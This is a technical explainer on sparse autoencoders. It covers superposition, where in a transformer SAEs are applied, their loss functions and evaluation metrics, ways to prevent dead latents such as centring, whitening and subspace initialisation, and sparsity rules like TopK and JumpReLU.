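# Sparse autoencoders across word embeddings, language model components and other modalities

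## What a sparse autoencoder is and what it can be trained on

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that rewrites a vector, meaning a list of numbers, as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Researchers mostly use SAEs to study other neural networks. A large network computes with vectors that have hundreds or thousands of entries, and the individual entries are often hard for a person to interpret. An SAE describes the same vector as a short list of active units, called latents, each with a strength and a direction. Researchers hope that each latent matches a feature, which is a property that the studied network represents, such as "this text is in Arabic script". A latent is part of the SAE and may not match any feature, though many papers call both "features".

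### Neurons and superposition

A neural network turns its input into vectors by repeated arithmetic. A language model first cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector for each. Its layers then multiply the vectors by matrices of learned weights and pass some of the results through a simple nonlinear function. A common one is ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive numbers unchanged. A neuron is one entry of a vector that such a function outputs, and its activation is the value of that entry.

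Some neurons stand for one thing, but many are polysemantic, meaning they fire on several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) gives two examples: a neuron in a vision model that responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars, and a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

The usual explanation is the superposition hypothesis, which holds that networks store more features than they have dimensions by using overlapping directions. An n-dimensional space can hold only n mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of *nearly* perpendicular directions grows exponentially with n. The overlap causes interference, so when one feature is on, every feature whose direction overlaps with it looks slightly on too. If most features are off most of the time, there is little interference,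 and a function like ReLU can filter out much of it.

In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) deliberately produced superposition by training tiny networks to represent five features of unequal importance in two dimensions. When the features were always on, the network kept the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was off 80% of the time, the network kept four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon. The paper acknowledges that nobody knows how much of this applies to real networks.

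Polysemantic neurons do not prove superposition. Bricken and colleagues describe a model with a single on-off neuron and four contexts that never occur together, each with its own correct next token. If the neuron fires only in the first context, the average loss (the standard penalty for giving the right token a low probability) is ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If it fires in two of the four, the loss is ln 2, about 0.69. Training therefore favours the polysemantic neuron, even though the model has no superposition.

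### Where in a transformer the vectors come from

Nearly all current language models are transformers. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the design in a way that makes it easy to mark the places, or sites, from which researchers take vectors. One token's path goes like this:

1. The model looks up the token in a table. The result is the token embedding.
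2. That vector starts the residual stream, the running vector for this token. Every later part of the model reads from the stream and adds its own result to it, so at any depth the stream is the embedding plus everything that earlier layers have added.
3. The attention part of the layer runs several heads side by side. Each head computes a vector for every token it can see, mixes these according to a set of weights (the attention pattern), multiplies the mixture by an output matrix and adds it to the stream. Only attention moves information from one token to another. What it adds is the attention output.
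4. The MLP layer then treats each token separately. It multiplies the stream vector up to a wider one, typically four times as wide, applies the nonlinearity, and multiplies the result back down. This gives two sites: the MLP neurons in the wide middle, and the MLP output that goes into the stream.

Steps 3 and 4 repeat for every layer, and a last matrix turns the final stream vector into a score for each possible next token.

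Unlike the other sites, the MLP neurons have special axes, because the nonlinearity acts on each entry separately, so a feature may line up with a single neuron. The residual stream has no such axes. Rotating it, and every matrix that touches it to match, would give exactly the same model, so there is no reason to expect a single entry of the stream to mean anything. The stream is also crowded, since halfway through a 50-layer model, about 100 neurons in earlier layers have written to it for every dimension it has.

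This difference matters for a dispute, still going on in late 2026, over whether researchers gave up on neurons too early. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found MLP neurons to be as sparse a basis as SAEs. Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, made the boldest case for neurons that October in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. Cammarata argues that superposition was the wrong explanation for the muddled neurons of InceptionV1, an early vision model, and instead blames architectural problems and weak tools. In the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of neuron "poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation) have one main function. That estimate comes from preliminary audits and, as Cammarata acknowledges, depends on the threshold for weak activations and on what counts as one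 function.

Firmer measurements followed in November. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, set the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in one model's expert layers to zero, and the model's loss rose by only 2.9%. They grant that some neurons are polysemantic. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, examined what a neuron adds to the output rather than what makes it fire. They found that it added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. One neuron adds the token "John" both for the password cracker John the Ripper and for the Gospel writer John. A reply by inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, extended the sparsity test to 23 open models. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number of them. In the Gemma 3 family,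 the count per token rose with model size from about 14,000 to about 286,000.

So the case for running an SAE on MLP neurons is weaker than it looked in 2023. This affects other sites much less, because a residual stream or a word embedding has no neurons to analyze instead of SAE features.

Sparse autoencoders are also often trained on three other kinds of vector. A static word embedding gives each word one vector in every context, so "bank" has the same vector whether it refers to rivers or money. A transformer's token embeddings are also a fixed table, but they are only the input to its layers. A text embedding is a single vector for a whole sentence or passage, produced by a model trained to place passages with similar meanings close together. An image-patch vector comes from a vision transformer, which cuts a picture into small squares and processes each square as a language model processes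 a token. After the first layer, each square's vector also contains information from other squares.

### The equations

Let x be a vector with n entries, and let the SAE have m latents, with m usually several times larger than n. The encoder and the decoder are:

f = ReLU(W(x − b) + c)

x̂ = Df + b

W is the encoder matrix, D the decoder matrix, and b and c are learned offsets called biases. The list f holds the m activations. Column i of D is the decoder direction dᵢ of latent i, with its length fixed at 1, and all the columns together are the dictionary. Written out, the reconstruction x̂ is b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ, where most of the f's should be zero. Training adjusts W, D, b and c to minimise, on average over many vectors:

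‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₘ)

The first term is the reconstruction loss, the squared distance between the original and the copy. The second is the L1 penalty, which is proportional to the total activation because a plain count of active latents gives no useful gradient for training. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) explains that the directions need a fixed length because the SAE could otherwise avoid the penalty by shrinking every activation and lengthening every direction to compensate. The paper also ties the two matrices together, so that each latent detects and writes the same direction, while Bricken and colleagues learn the matrices separately.

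Raising the penalty weight λ pushes more activations to zero but loses information, while lowering it gives more accurate reconstructions that are harder to interpret (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025, *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders*). Without a penalty, an SAE with more latents than input dimensions can pass its input through unchanged. Later designs replace the penalty with other rules, such as TopK, which keeps a fixed number of the largest activations.

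### Three directions in a plane

A small example shows what sparsity contributes. It has three directions of length 1 in a plane, d₁, d₂ and d₃, each 120 degrees from the others. This triangle is one of the arrangements that appeared in the toy models of superposition. The dot product of any two directions is −0.5, and the three add up to zero. The encoder uses the same three directions and has no biases.

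If the input is 2d₁, its dot products with the three directions are 2, −1 and −1. ReLU sets the negative values to zero, leaving activations of 2, 0 and 0, so the decoder returns exactly 2d₁. Without ReLU, the output would be 2d₁ − d₂ − d₃, which equals 3d₁ and is 1.5 times the correct length.

If the input is d₁ + d₂, the dot products are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so the activations are 0.5, 0.5 and 0. The copy is ½(d₁ + d₂), which points in the right direction but is half as long as the input. The right latents are on, but each is at half strength because the dot product of d₁ and d₂ is −0.5. Activations of 1, 1 and 0 would reproduce the input exactly, but this one-pass encoder doesn't find them. If all three features are on at equal strength, their sum is the zero vector, so no encoder could distinguish it from an empty input.

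The same triangle shows why good reconstruction is not enough. The activations 3, 1 and 1 rebuild 2d₁ as perfectly as 2, 0 and 0 do. Only the penalty separates the two codes, since the total activation is 5 for the first and 2 for the second. Whenever a dictionary has more directions than the space has dimensions, each vector has infinitely many codes, and the SAE selects one based on the assumption that few latents are on. That is a good way to choose if the network really does work with few features at a time. Otherwise, the SAE can return a sparse code that has little to do with how the network made the vector. A plane is an extreme case, because directions can overlap far less in a thousand dimensions.

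### The usual measures

L0 is the average number of latents active per input. In the triangle, it is 1 for the first vector and 2 for the second.

Explained variance is the share of the vectors' variation that the reconstruction captures. It equals 1 minus the ratio of the total squared error to the vectors' total squared distance from their mean. The score can be high even when the errors are large. If the mean is zero, an SAE that reconstructed every vector at half its length would still score 75%.

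Loss recovered measures how replacing a vector with its SAE reconstruction affects the studied model's predictions. Researchers compare the loss after this replacement with the model's original loss and its loss when the vector is replaced with zeros. The score is (loss with zeros − loss with SAE) / (loss with zeros − original loss). Bricken and colleagues report 79% for an SAE with 4,096 latents on the MLP neurons of a one-layer model, and 94.5% for one with 131,072 latents.

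These percentages overstate the SAE's quality when replacing activations with zeros greatly increases the loss. Suppose the original loss is 3.0, zeros raise it to 10.0 and the SAE raises it to 3.5. The SAE scores 93%, yet a 0.5 increase in loss can be the difference between a good model and one trained with much less compute. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that inserting one of the best SAEs of the time into a residual stream reduced the model's performance to that of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the compute. A commenter, leogao, agreed that the zero baseline gives "misleadingly big numbers". It is useful to report the increase in loss alongside the percentage.

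A dead latent does not activate on any input in a large sample. In the SAE with 4,096 latents, 168 never activated on 100 million examples, and another 292 activated on fewer than one in a million. Dead latents waste dictionary space, so an SAE can learn fewer features than its nominal dictionary size.

The automated interpretability score measures whether a person could say what a latent is for, which the other measures leave out. A language model reads passages where the latent fires and writes a description. A model then uses only that description to predict where the latent will fire in new text, and the score is the correlation between predicted and actual firing. Among the first five latents in one of Cunningham and colleagues' dictionaries, the description "instances of the letter 'W' and words beginning with 'w'" scored 0.55, while "actions performed by a subject or object" scored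 −0.11. Many polysemantic neurons seem to respond to a single concept in their strongest examples, so Bricken and colleagues sampled passages from the whole range of activation. EleutherAI, an open research group, also shows the describing model which next tokens a latent promotes, because two latents can fire in similar places but have different effects.

### From photographs to any set of vectors

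The idea predates its use on language models. In 1996, the neuroscientists Bruno Olshausen and David Field took small patches of natural photographs and learned a dictionary of elements, such that each patch could be rebuilt from only a few of them. Although they hadn't built edges into the method, the elements it learned were short edges at particular positions and angles, much like the patterns that activate cells in the first visual area of the brain.

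Olshausen and Field's sparse coding searches for a good set of activations for every new patch. An autoencoder replaces this search with an encoder, a single matrix multiplication followed by a nonlinearity, which is faster but, as the triangle shows, less exact. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, trace the L1 version to Coates and Ng in 2011 and the k-sparse autoencoder, which keeps only the k largest activations, to Makhzani and Frey in 2014. Both were applied directly to images and again found edges. A few years later SPINE applied a sparse autoencoder to word embeddings, and in 2023 researchers applied the method to activations inside language models.

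Bricken and colleagues tried several classic dictionary-learning methods before settling on the SAE, which is weaker. They chose it partly because it could scale to their 8 billion training vectors. They also worried that a stronger method could find structure that the network itself can't access. An SAE's encoder is about as powerful as an MLP layer, so the network could plausibly use the structure it finds.

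An SAE can be trained on any set of vectors, even ones that don't come from language or a neural network. Cunningham and colleagues state the problem for "a given set of vectors". Researchers have run SAEs on embeddings of text passages and on vision and biology models, often with few changes to the code. Training returns a dictionary even if the vectors are not sums of a few features, because the loss favors the best sparse approximation available and does not test whether the vectors have that structure.

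Readable latents don't necessarily show what a network has learned, because its vectors also carry patterns from the data and the SAE is trained on the mixture. To test for this, Bricken and colleagues shuffled the entries of each weight matrix in their one-layer model, which destroys what it had learned, and trained an SAE on the shuffled model. Many of the resulting latents fired on a single token, such as "span" or "file", and the researchers could make little sense of the rest. They concluded that training had given the real model a richer structure than the text alone supplies. They also checked that latents of the intact model changed its predictions in the expected direction, which is better evidence because the SAE isn't trained on those effects. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) are less reassured. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, they count SAEs among the methods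 that can give plausible-looking explanations of networks with random weights.

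## Measuring and preparing the vectors before training

SAE settings that work on one set of vectors can fail on another. Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs with identical settings on language, image, protein and genome models. Almost no latents were dead on GPT-2, an early language model, but 72% were on AlphaFold3, which predicts the structures of proteins and other biological molecules. The type of data can't be the whole explanation, because the rate also varied within single models. In ESM3, a protein language model, it fell from over 80% in early layers to under 20% in later ones. Most of the difference comes from the geometry of the vectors, which researchers can measure before training an SAE.

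### How a constant offset produces dead latents

In the layers with many dead latents, a few entries of the vector have large, nearly constant values on every input. Simon and colleagues call these activation outliers. They differ from the better-known spikes that occur only on particular tokens.

The damage happens in the encoder. A latent's pre-activation is the number the encoder computes for it before applying ReLU. If the biases start at zero, this is the dot product of the latent's encoder direction wᵢ with the input x. Writing μ for the mean of all the vectors, it splits into two parts:

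wᵢ · x = wᵢ · μ + wᵢ · (x − μ)

The first part, the shift, is the same for every input, while the second, the signal, depends on the input. Suppose one entry is always about 1,000 and the others vary around zero with a standard deviation of 1. A latent with a weight of +0.01 on the constant entry gets a shift of +10, while the rest of the vector typically moves its pre-activation by only about 1, so it fires on every input. With a weight of −0.01, it would never fire. Only latents with a weight very close to zero on that entry respond to what the input contains.

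The ratio γ = ‖μ‖/‖σ‖ measures how bad the problem is, where ‖μ‖ is the length of the mean vector and ‖σ‖ is the length of the vector of the entries' standard deviations. If the example has 1,000 varying entries, ‖σ‖ is √1000 ≈ 32, and γ is also about 32.

A latent can be dead from the start in two ways. If its shift is very negative, no input raises its pre-activation above zero, so ReLU always sets it to zero. In a TopK SAE, a latent can also be positive on many inputs but never reach the top k, because the same latents with large positive shifts always rank higher.

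### Predicting the number of dead latents

Both death rates follow from γ. Encoder directions usually start as random unit vectors. In d dimensions, the dot product of such a vector with a fixed vector is roughly normal, with mean zero and standard deviation equal to the fixed vector's length divided by √d. The shifts therefore have a standard deviation of ‖μ‖/√d across latents, and a latent's signal has a standard deviation of about ‖σ‖/√d across inputs.

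Over N inputs, the largest signal a latent receives is about C standard deviations, where C = Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/N) and Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. For 100,000 inputs, C is about 4.26. A latent is dead if its shift is more negative than that largest signal can make up for, that is, if it lies below −C‖σ‖/√d. Dividing by the standard deviation of the shifts cancels √d and leaves:

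share of latents that are never positive = Φ(−C/γ)

In a TopK SAE the bar is higher than zero. When γ is large, the shifts dominate and the ranking hardly changes from input to input, so the bar sits at the shift that only k of the n latents exceed. That is t_k standard deviations above the average shift, with t_k = Φ⁻¹(1 − k/n), and the formula becomes:

share of latents that never reach the top k = Φ(t_k − C/γ)

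For k = 64 and n = 8,192, t_k is about 2.42. The predictions are then:

| γ | Never positive | Never in the top k |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8% | 84% |
| 15 | 39% | 98% |
| no upper limit | 50% | 99.2% |

The last column includes the latents in the middle one, since a latent that is never positive never reaches the top k. The middle column stops at 50% because random directions are equally likely to point with the mean or against it. The second formula is accurate only above about γ = 3. Below that, the signal changes the ranking of the latents from one input to the next, so there is no fixed threshold for reaching the top k.

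Simon and colleagues first checked the formulas on synthetic vectors, where they could set γ directly, and the number of dead latents rose steadily with γ. They then measured γ and the death rate at initialisation for 454 combinations of model and layer, without having fitted the formulas to any of these models. The rank correlation between the two (1 would mean identical orderings) was 0.82 for latents that were never positive and 0.89 for latents that never reached the top k.

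A few very long vectors make γ misleadingly low because they inflate ‖σ‖ more than ‖μ‖, although a vector's length has no effect on which latents rank highest for it. Simon and colleagues therefore normalise each vector before computing γ, even when the SAE will train on the original vectors. In the image model DINOv3-7B, this raised γ by a factor of 5.3 in the median layer. Without normalisation, the layers with higher γ appeared to have fewer dead latents. The formula for never-positive latents can also predict too many of them, because real signals sometimes have heavier tails than a normal distribution. In layer 29 of ESM3, the largest signal was typically 8 standard deviations instead of the 4.3 expected under a normal distribution, enough to activate latents that the formula counts as dead.

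### Why longer training is a poor remedy

The SAE's bias b can learn the mean, so training should eventually fix the problem, but very slowly. A dead latent contributes nothing to the reconstruction and gets no gradient, so it can recover only if something else changes.

Latents that are positive but outranked can recover when other latents change. The latents that fire on every input first learn to reconstruct the mean, and their activations later shrink, which lowers the activation needed to enter the top k. With synthetic vectors at γ = 20, most outranked latents recovered this way within about 200,000 training steps.

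Latents that are never positive can become active only if the bias changes, and they stayed dead permanently when Simon and colleagues froze it. The bias learns slowly for two reasons. First, large inputs amplify the effect of a change in an encoder weight but not the effect of a change in the bias. Second, once the active latents have learned to rebuild the mean, little error remains to push the bias towards it. At γ of 5 or less, the bias reached about 99% of the mean in 200,000 steps. At γ of 30 or more, it had covered only 50–70% of the distance after 2 million steps, and 75–90% of latents were still dead.

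*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) introduced AuxK, an auxiliary loss that is the standard remedy for dead latents. It trains dead latents to reconstruct the error that the active ones leave. But it applies ReLU first, so it gives no gradient to a latent whose pre-activation is negative, and it doesn't make the bias learn faster. It helps by preventing new deaths during the recovery, when the active latents reduce their activations and some would otherwise fall below zero and die. At γ between about 10 and 20, these new deaths make up much of the lasting damage, so AuxK helps a lot. At γ of 30 or more, AuxK can do little for most of the never-positive latents because they were dead from the start.

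The recovery of dead latents also depends on the absolute size of the mean, which γ does not measure. AlphaFold3 and layer 9 of ESM3 both have a γ of about 15, and about 98% of latents start dead in both. But the mean vector is about 160 times longer in AlphaFold3, and after equal training 98% of its latents were still dead, compared with 83% for ESM3.

### Subtracting the mean

Subtracting the mean before encoding, known as mean-centring, removes the shift and leaves only the signal. Researchers can get the same effect by setting the bias b to the mean at the start of training, which adds no computation at run time. Without any auxiliary loss, centring reduced dead latents at initialisation from 83% to nearly zero on ESM3 and from 98% to under 5% on AlphaFold3. In a full training run on layer 24 of ESM3, the plain SAE ended with about 75% of its latents dead and the AuxK version with about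 25%, while the centred one stayed near zero.

Besides reducing the number of dead latents, centring helped the latents match known features. On synthetic data, Simon and colleagues compared each true feature direction with its closest match in the dictionary. The average cosine similarity (1 means the same direction) was 0.97 with centring and 0.38 without. On ESM3, a centred SAE matched more known biological concepts than an uncentred one with four times as many latents.

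In four of the 19 models, a few tokens with extremely long vectors pulled the ordinary mean far from where most vectors lie. In one layer of DINOv3-B, subtracting this mean increased dead latents from 58% to 92%. Subtracting the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the vectors, reduced dead latents to zero. Simon and colleagues compute the geometric median from only 500 tokens and recommend it as the default.

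Researchers handle centring differently. Bricken and colleagues started their bias at the centre of the data, but Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) describes a later recipe that starts it at zero and still leaves fewer than 1% of latents dead on the company's own language models. Simon and colleagues could also train an SAE with no dead latents on every language model they tried, which makes that result less surprising. Starting at zero becomes risky when someone applies the recipe to a protein or image model. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) describes another approach, which compensates for each latent's shift separately. It uses a sample of the data to set each latent's encoder bias so that the latent fires on a fixed share of inputs, 10,000/m for a dictionary of m latents.

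Centring also helps SAEs that don't use TopK, but the number of dead latents can be a misleading measure for them. JumpReLU SAEs, which set activations below a learned threshold to zero, had no dead latents on AlphaFold3 after centring, but they had more than 640 active latents per input instead of the target of 64.

### When the variation lies in too few directions

Centring failed on the representative middle layer of one model, the genome model Evo1. It reduced dead latents at initialisation from 96% to 73%, and about 58% were still dead after training. Four of Evo1's 4,096 principal components, the perpendicular directions along which the data vary most, account for 99% of the variance. Random encoder directions that line up with those four get a strong signal, while the rest get a weak one and rarely reach the top k.

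Effective rank measures this kind of concentration. Take the singular values s₁, s₂, … of the centred data, which are proportional to the standard deviations along the principal components. Divide each by their sum to get shares pᵢ, and compute:

effective rank = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

The effective rank equals the number of dimensions if all the directions vary equally, and 1 if one direction has all the variation. For four directions with standard deviations of 10, 1, 1 and 1, it is about 2.2, or 55% of the number of dimensions.

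Papers compute effective rank differently, so readers can't apply a threshold from one paper to a number calculated another way. Simon and colleagues use variances instead of standard deviations. The same four directions then have shares proportional to 100, 1, 1 and 1, and the effective rank is about 1.2, or 29%.

Whitening removes the concentration altogether. It rotates the centred vectors onto their principal components and divides each component by its standard deviation:

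z = D^(−1/2) Eᵀ (x − μ)

The columns of E are the principal components and D holds their variances, with a small constant added to avoid dividing by nearly zero. After whitening, the vectors vary equally in every direction. Whitening eliminated dead latents at initialisation in every model that Simon and colleagues tested, including Evo1. When they gradually equalised Evo1's variances, the number of dead latents fell steadily, which is good evidence that concentrated variance causes latents to die. Rescaling each original entry to the same variance reduced the share of dead latents only to 49%, because it leaves the entries correlated.

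Simon and colleagues suggest whitening when the effective rank, computed from variances, is below about 2% of the dimensions. Their measurements suggest this threshold is only a rough guide. After centring, 26% of latents were dead in a protein model whose effective rank was 1.22% of its dimensions, but only 2% were dead in an image model at 1.30%, and none in an image generator at 1.80%. Milder cases also matter less, because death rates of 20–25% at initialisation can fall to near zero during training.

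If the SAE's error is measured in whitened coordinates, a direction that originally had a thousandth of the variance counts as much as the largest one, even though it may be noise. In *Data Whitening Improves Sparse Autoencoder Learning*, Sarawatula and Klindt (2025) keep the original weighting by converting the output back to the original coordinates before computing the error. Even so, whitening lowered explained variance by about 5% in their tests on two language models, from 0.837 to 0.794 for TopK SAEs.

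They still argue for whitening by default because it made the latents more useful. For both ReLU and TopK SAEs, the average accuracy of single-latent classifiers on 35 yes-or-no tasks rose from about 0.75 to 0.81. The ReLU SAEs also improved on two tests of whether removing a few latents affects only the intended concept, although one score's 372% increase was only from 0.021 to 0.098. Neither score changed significantly for TopK SAEs. So for a TopK SAE on vectors without severe concentration, the evidence for whitening comes mostly from the single-latent classifiers, and a researcher who cares about reconstruction could reasonably skip it.

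### Starting inside the active subspace

Attention outputs have a milder form of the same problem. In *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) used singular values to measure the effective rank of activations in several language models. The effective rank was about 60% of the dimensions for attention outputs and about 90% for MLP outputs and residual streams. In the middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B, the top 39% of directions in the attention output recovered 99% of the loss, while the MLP output and residual stream each needed more than 95% of their directions. Much of the reduction in rank comes from the output matrix, which maps the heads' results into overlapping parts of the residual stream.

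The pattern has exceptions. In the middle layer of Qwen3-8B, on computer code, the residual stream had an effective rank of 2,000 and the attention output 2,410. The attention output also had the higher effective rank in Qwen3-4B on ordinary text. Measuring the vectors' effective rank is therefore safer than assuming it from the site they come from.

Wang and colleagues found many more dead latents at the sites with low effective rank. These are their figures for Llama-3.1-8B, with 32,768 latents and an L0 of 32:

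| Layer | Attention output | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 90% dead | 7% dead |
| 15 | 80% dead | 46% dead |
| 23 | 70% dead | 0.3% dead |

Effective rank can't be the only cause, since the residual stream's is almost the same in all three layers, between 3,611 and 3,664. Wang and colleagues say they have shown a correlation but haven't resolved the mechanism. Their SAEs also start with biases at zero, so a mean offset may account for some of the deaths.

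Their remedy, active subspace initialisation, changes the SAE's starting weights and leaves the vectors alone:

1. Subtract the mean from a batch of vectors and compute the principal directions.
2. Keep the top few, by default 768 out of 4,096.
3. Draw random decoder directions as usual and project each one onto the space that those directions span.
4. Set the encoder to the transpose of the decoder, then train normally.

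Every latent then starts in a part of the space where the data vary. With 32,768 latents and an L0 of 50, an ordinary TopK SAE had about 16,000 dead latents, one with AuxK had 55 and one with the new initialisation had 4. The new initialisation also gave slightly better reconstruction than AuxK. Starting in a random subspace of the same size gave worse results, so the choice of directions matters. In a blind rating, the latents from the new initialisation were about as easy to interpret as those of the ordinary SAE.

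In a dictionary of one million latents, Wang and colleagues cut the share of dead latents from 87% to under 1% by combining the new initialisation with a different optimiser, SparseAdam. At this size, the new initialisation alone left more dead latents than AuxK did. The usual optimiser, Adam, keeps a running average of past gradients for each weight. When a latent has been inactive for a long time, this average is out of date, and the next update can be so large that it switches the latent off again. SparseAdam updates the average only when the latent is active.

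The method brought almost no benefit on a near-full-rank residual stream. In layer 7 of Llama-3.1-8B, it left 5,308 dead latents where AuxK left 98, although it reconstructed the vectors better. It also does little when training begins with many active latents and gradually reduces them, because the latents' directions drift out of the subspace in the meantime. Anthropic's 2025 recipe begins this way, with about 10,000 active latents per input, so the two remedies don't combine well. On Evo1, Simon and colleagues found that the method prevented dead latents only if they kept one or two directions, which confines the dictionary to a line or a plane, so whitening is the better choice there.

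### Deaths that preparation cannot prevent

Some latents are active at first but die during training, which can happen when the learning rate or sparsity penalty is too high. In one centred SAE with no dead latents at initialisation, a very large L1 penalty killed about 80% of them. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), which tests SAEs on synthetic data with known features, found that dead latents increased at an L0 of 15 in two newer designs, BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs, even with the auxiliary loss. Many of these latents did fire, but too rarely to register in the sample. The paper attributes the increase to training having settled on a poor solution.

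### Rescaling the lengths

Vectors from different sites can differ in length by several orders of magnitude, which changes the effect of a given sparsity penalty. If every vector becomes 10 times longer, the squared error grows 100-fold but the L1 penalty grows only 10-fold, so the same λ is effectively 10 times weaker. A penalty on the number of active latents doesn't grow at all, so it becomes 100 times weaker.

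The usual solution is to multiply all the vectors from a site by one constant. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, trained more than 400 SAEs across the layers of Google's Gemma 2 models and chose the constant to make the mean squared length 1. This let them reuse settings between layers and sites. After training, they folded the constant into the SAE's weights so users can feed in the original vectors. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, kept the rule for Gemma 3 and applied it to each layer separately in SAE variants that read several layers at once. Anthropic instead scales the vectors to a mean length of √n, where n is the number of dimensions. For 4,096 dimensions that is 64, so the same value of λ has a quite different effect under the two conventions.

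Multiplying every vector by the same constant doesn't solve the earlier problems, because it scales μ and σ equally, which leaves γ unchanged, and doesn't affect the effective rank. It also preserves the relative differences in length between inputs. A vector twice as long as another can contribute four times the squared error, so training will prioritise reconstructing the long ones. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* avoids this by taking residual-stream vectors after the model's own layer normalisation, which gives them all about the same length. This is also the form in which the next part of the model receives them.

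Normalising each vector isn't a substitute for centring. On ESM3, normalisation reduced dead latents to about 20%, but the SAE matched fewer biological concepts than one trained on the raw vectors. A simpler precaution is to leave out the most unusual inputs, as Lieberum and colleagues do with padding and the markers for the start and end of a text.

### What to measure first

A sample of about 100,000 vectors is enough for these checks, and none of them requires training an SAE.

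1. **Lengths.** Remove special tokens and look at how long the vectors are. If lengths differ between sites, multiply each site's vectors by one constant. If they differ greatly between inputs at one site, consider normalising each vector, and expect the ordinary mean to be unreliable.
2. **γ, computed on normalised vectors.** Above about 3, centring is essential. Below that it is still worth doing, since it costs nothing. Use the geometric median.
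3. **Effective rank after centring.** Below about 2% of the dimensions when computed from variances, try whitening. Around 60% when computed from singular values, as in attention outputs, use active subspace initialisation, and add SparseAdam for very large dictionaries. Near 90%, neither is needed to prevent dead latents.
4. **Dead latents at initialisation.** Run the untrained SAE on the sample and count the latents that never fire. A high count means that the preparation hasn't worked. If the count starts near zero and rises later, look at the learning rate, the sparsity penalty and the optimiser.

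## Choosing the sparsity rule, the dictionary size and the training data

Once the vectors are ready, the next choice is how to limit the number of active latents. The original rule, ReLU with an L1 penalty, makes activations too weak, and most later rules began as attempts to fix that.

### ReLU with an L1 penalty

The L1 penalty, weighted by λ, grows with the strength of each activation as well as the number of active latents. If an input of length a points exactly along one decoder direction, training minimises (a − f)² + λf, where f is the latent's activation. The minimum is at f = a − λ/2, so the activation is too low by λ/2 even when the direction is perfect. Researchers call this shrinkage.

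In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI tested for shrinkage. They froze a trained decoder and the choice of active latents, then searched for activation values that improved reconstruction. In ReLU SAEs, these values tended to be higher than the original ones. Using them closed only part of the reconstruction gap between ReLU and newer rules, so shrinkage does not fully explain ReLU's worse reconstruction.

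*Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) describes another problem. When a feature is absent, its latent's pre-activation is often slightly positive instead of negative, so ReLU outputs it as an activation. Lowering the latent's bias removes these false positives but lowers the correct activations by the same amount. An early remedy, the Gated SAE, computes separately whether a latent fires and how strongly, and applies the L1 penalty only to the first computation.

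### TopK and BatchTopK

TopK keeps the k largest pre-activations for each input and sets the rest to zero:

f = TopK(W(x − b))

The loss is then the reconstruction error alone. Without an L1 penalty there is no shrinkage, and the researcher sets L0 directly instead of searching for the right λ. But every input gets the same number of latents, however simple or complex it is. Gao and colleagues called this "likely suboptimal" and would have preferred to fix only the average number.

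BatchTopK keeps the B × k largest pre-activations across a batch of B inputs, so the number of active latents can vary between inputs. In *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024) found that some inputs had one active latent and others had more than 80. Many of the inputs with very few were start-of-text markers, which carry little information. *Priors in Time* (2025) explains the difference mathematically by showing that TopK in effect sets a separate penalty on each input for activating a latent, while BatchTopK sets one penalty for the whole batch.

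After training, a fixed threshold θ replaces the ranking so that an input's code doesn't depend on the other inputs in its batch. Bussmann and colleagues set θ to the average, over many batches, of the smallest activation kept in each. BatchTopK reconstructed vectors better than TopK on both GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 2B, and it is still commonly used. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), for example, uses it for every SAE.

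### JumpReLU with an L0 penalty

JumpReLU gives each latent its own learned threshold θᵢ. If zᵢ is the pre-activation, then:

fᵢ = zᵢ if zᵢ > θᵢ, and 0 otherwise

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (number of active latents)

The penalty counts active latents and ignores their strength, so it causes no shrinkage. The difficulty is in training the thresholds. For any one input, a tiny change in θᵢ almost never switches a latent on or off, so the gradient is zero. The loss averaged over all inputs does change smoothly, and Rajamanoharan and colleagues derived its gradient:

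(E[2θᵢ dᵢ · (x − x̂) | zᵢ = θᵢ] − λ) × pᵢ(θᵢ)

The expectation E is the average amount by which reconstruction error would rise if the latent switched off for inputs whose pre-activation is exactly at the threshold, and λ is the amount by which the penalty would fall. The factor pᵢ(θᵢ) is the density of inputs at the threshold. Training raises the threshold when λ is larger than E and lowers it when E is larger. In practice, the estimate uses inputs whose pre-activations fall within a narrow window around the threshold.

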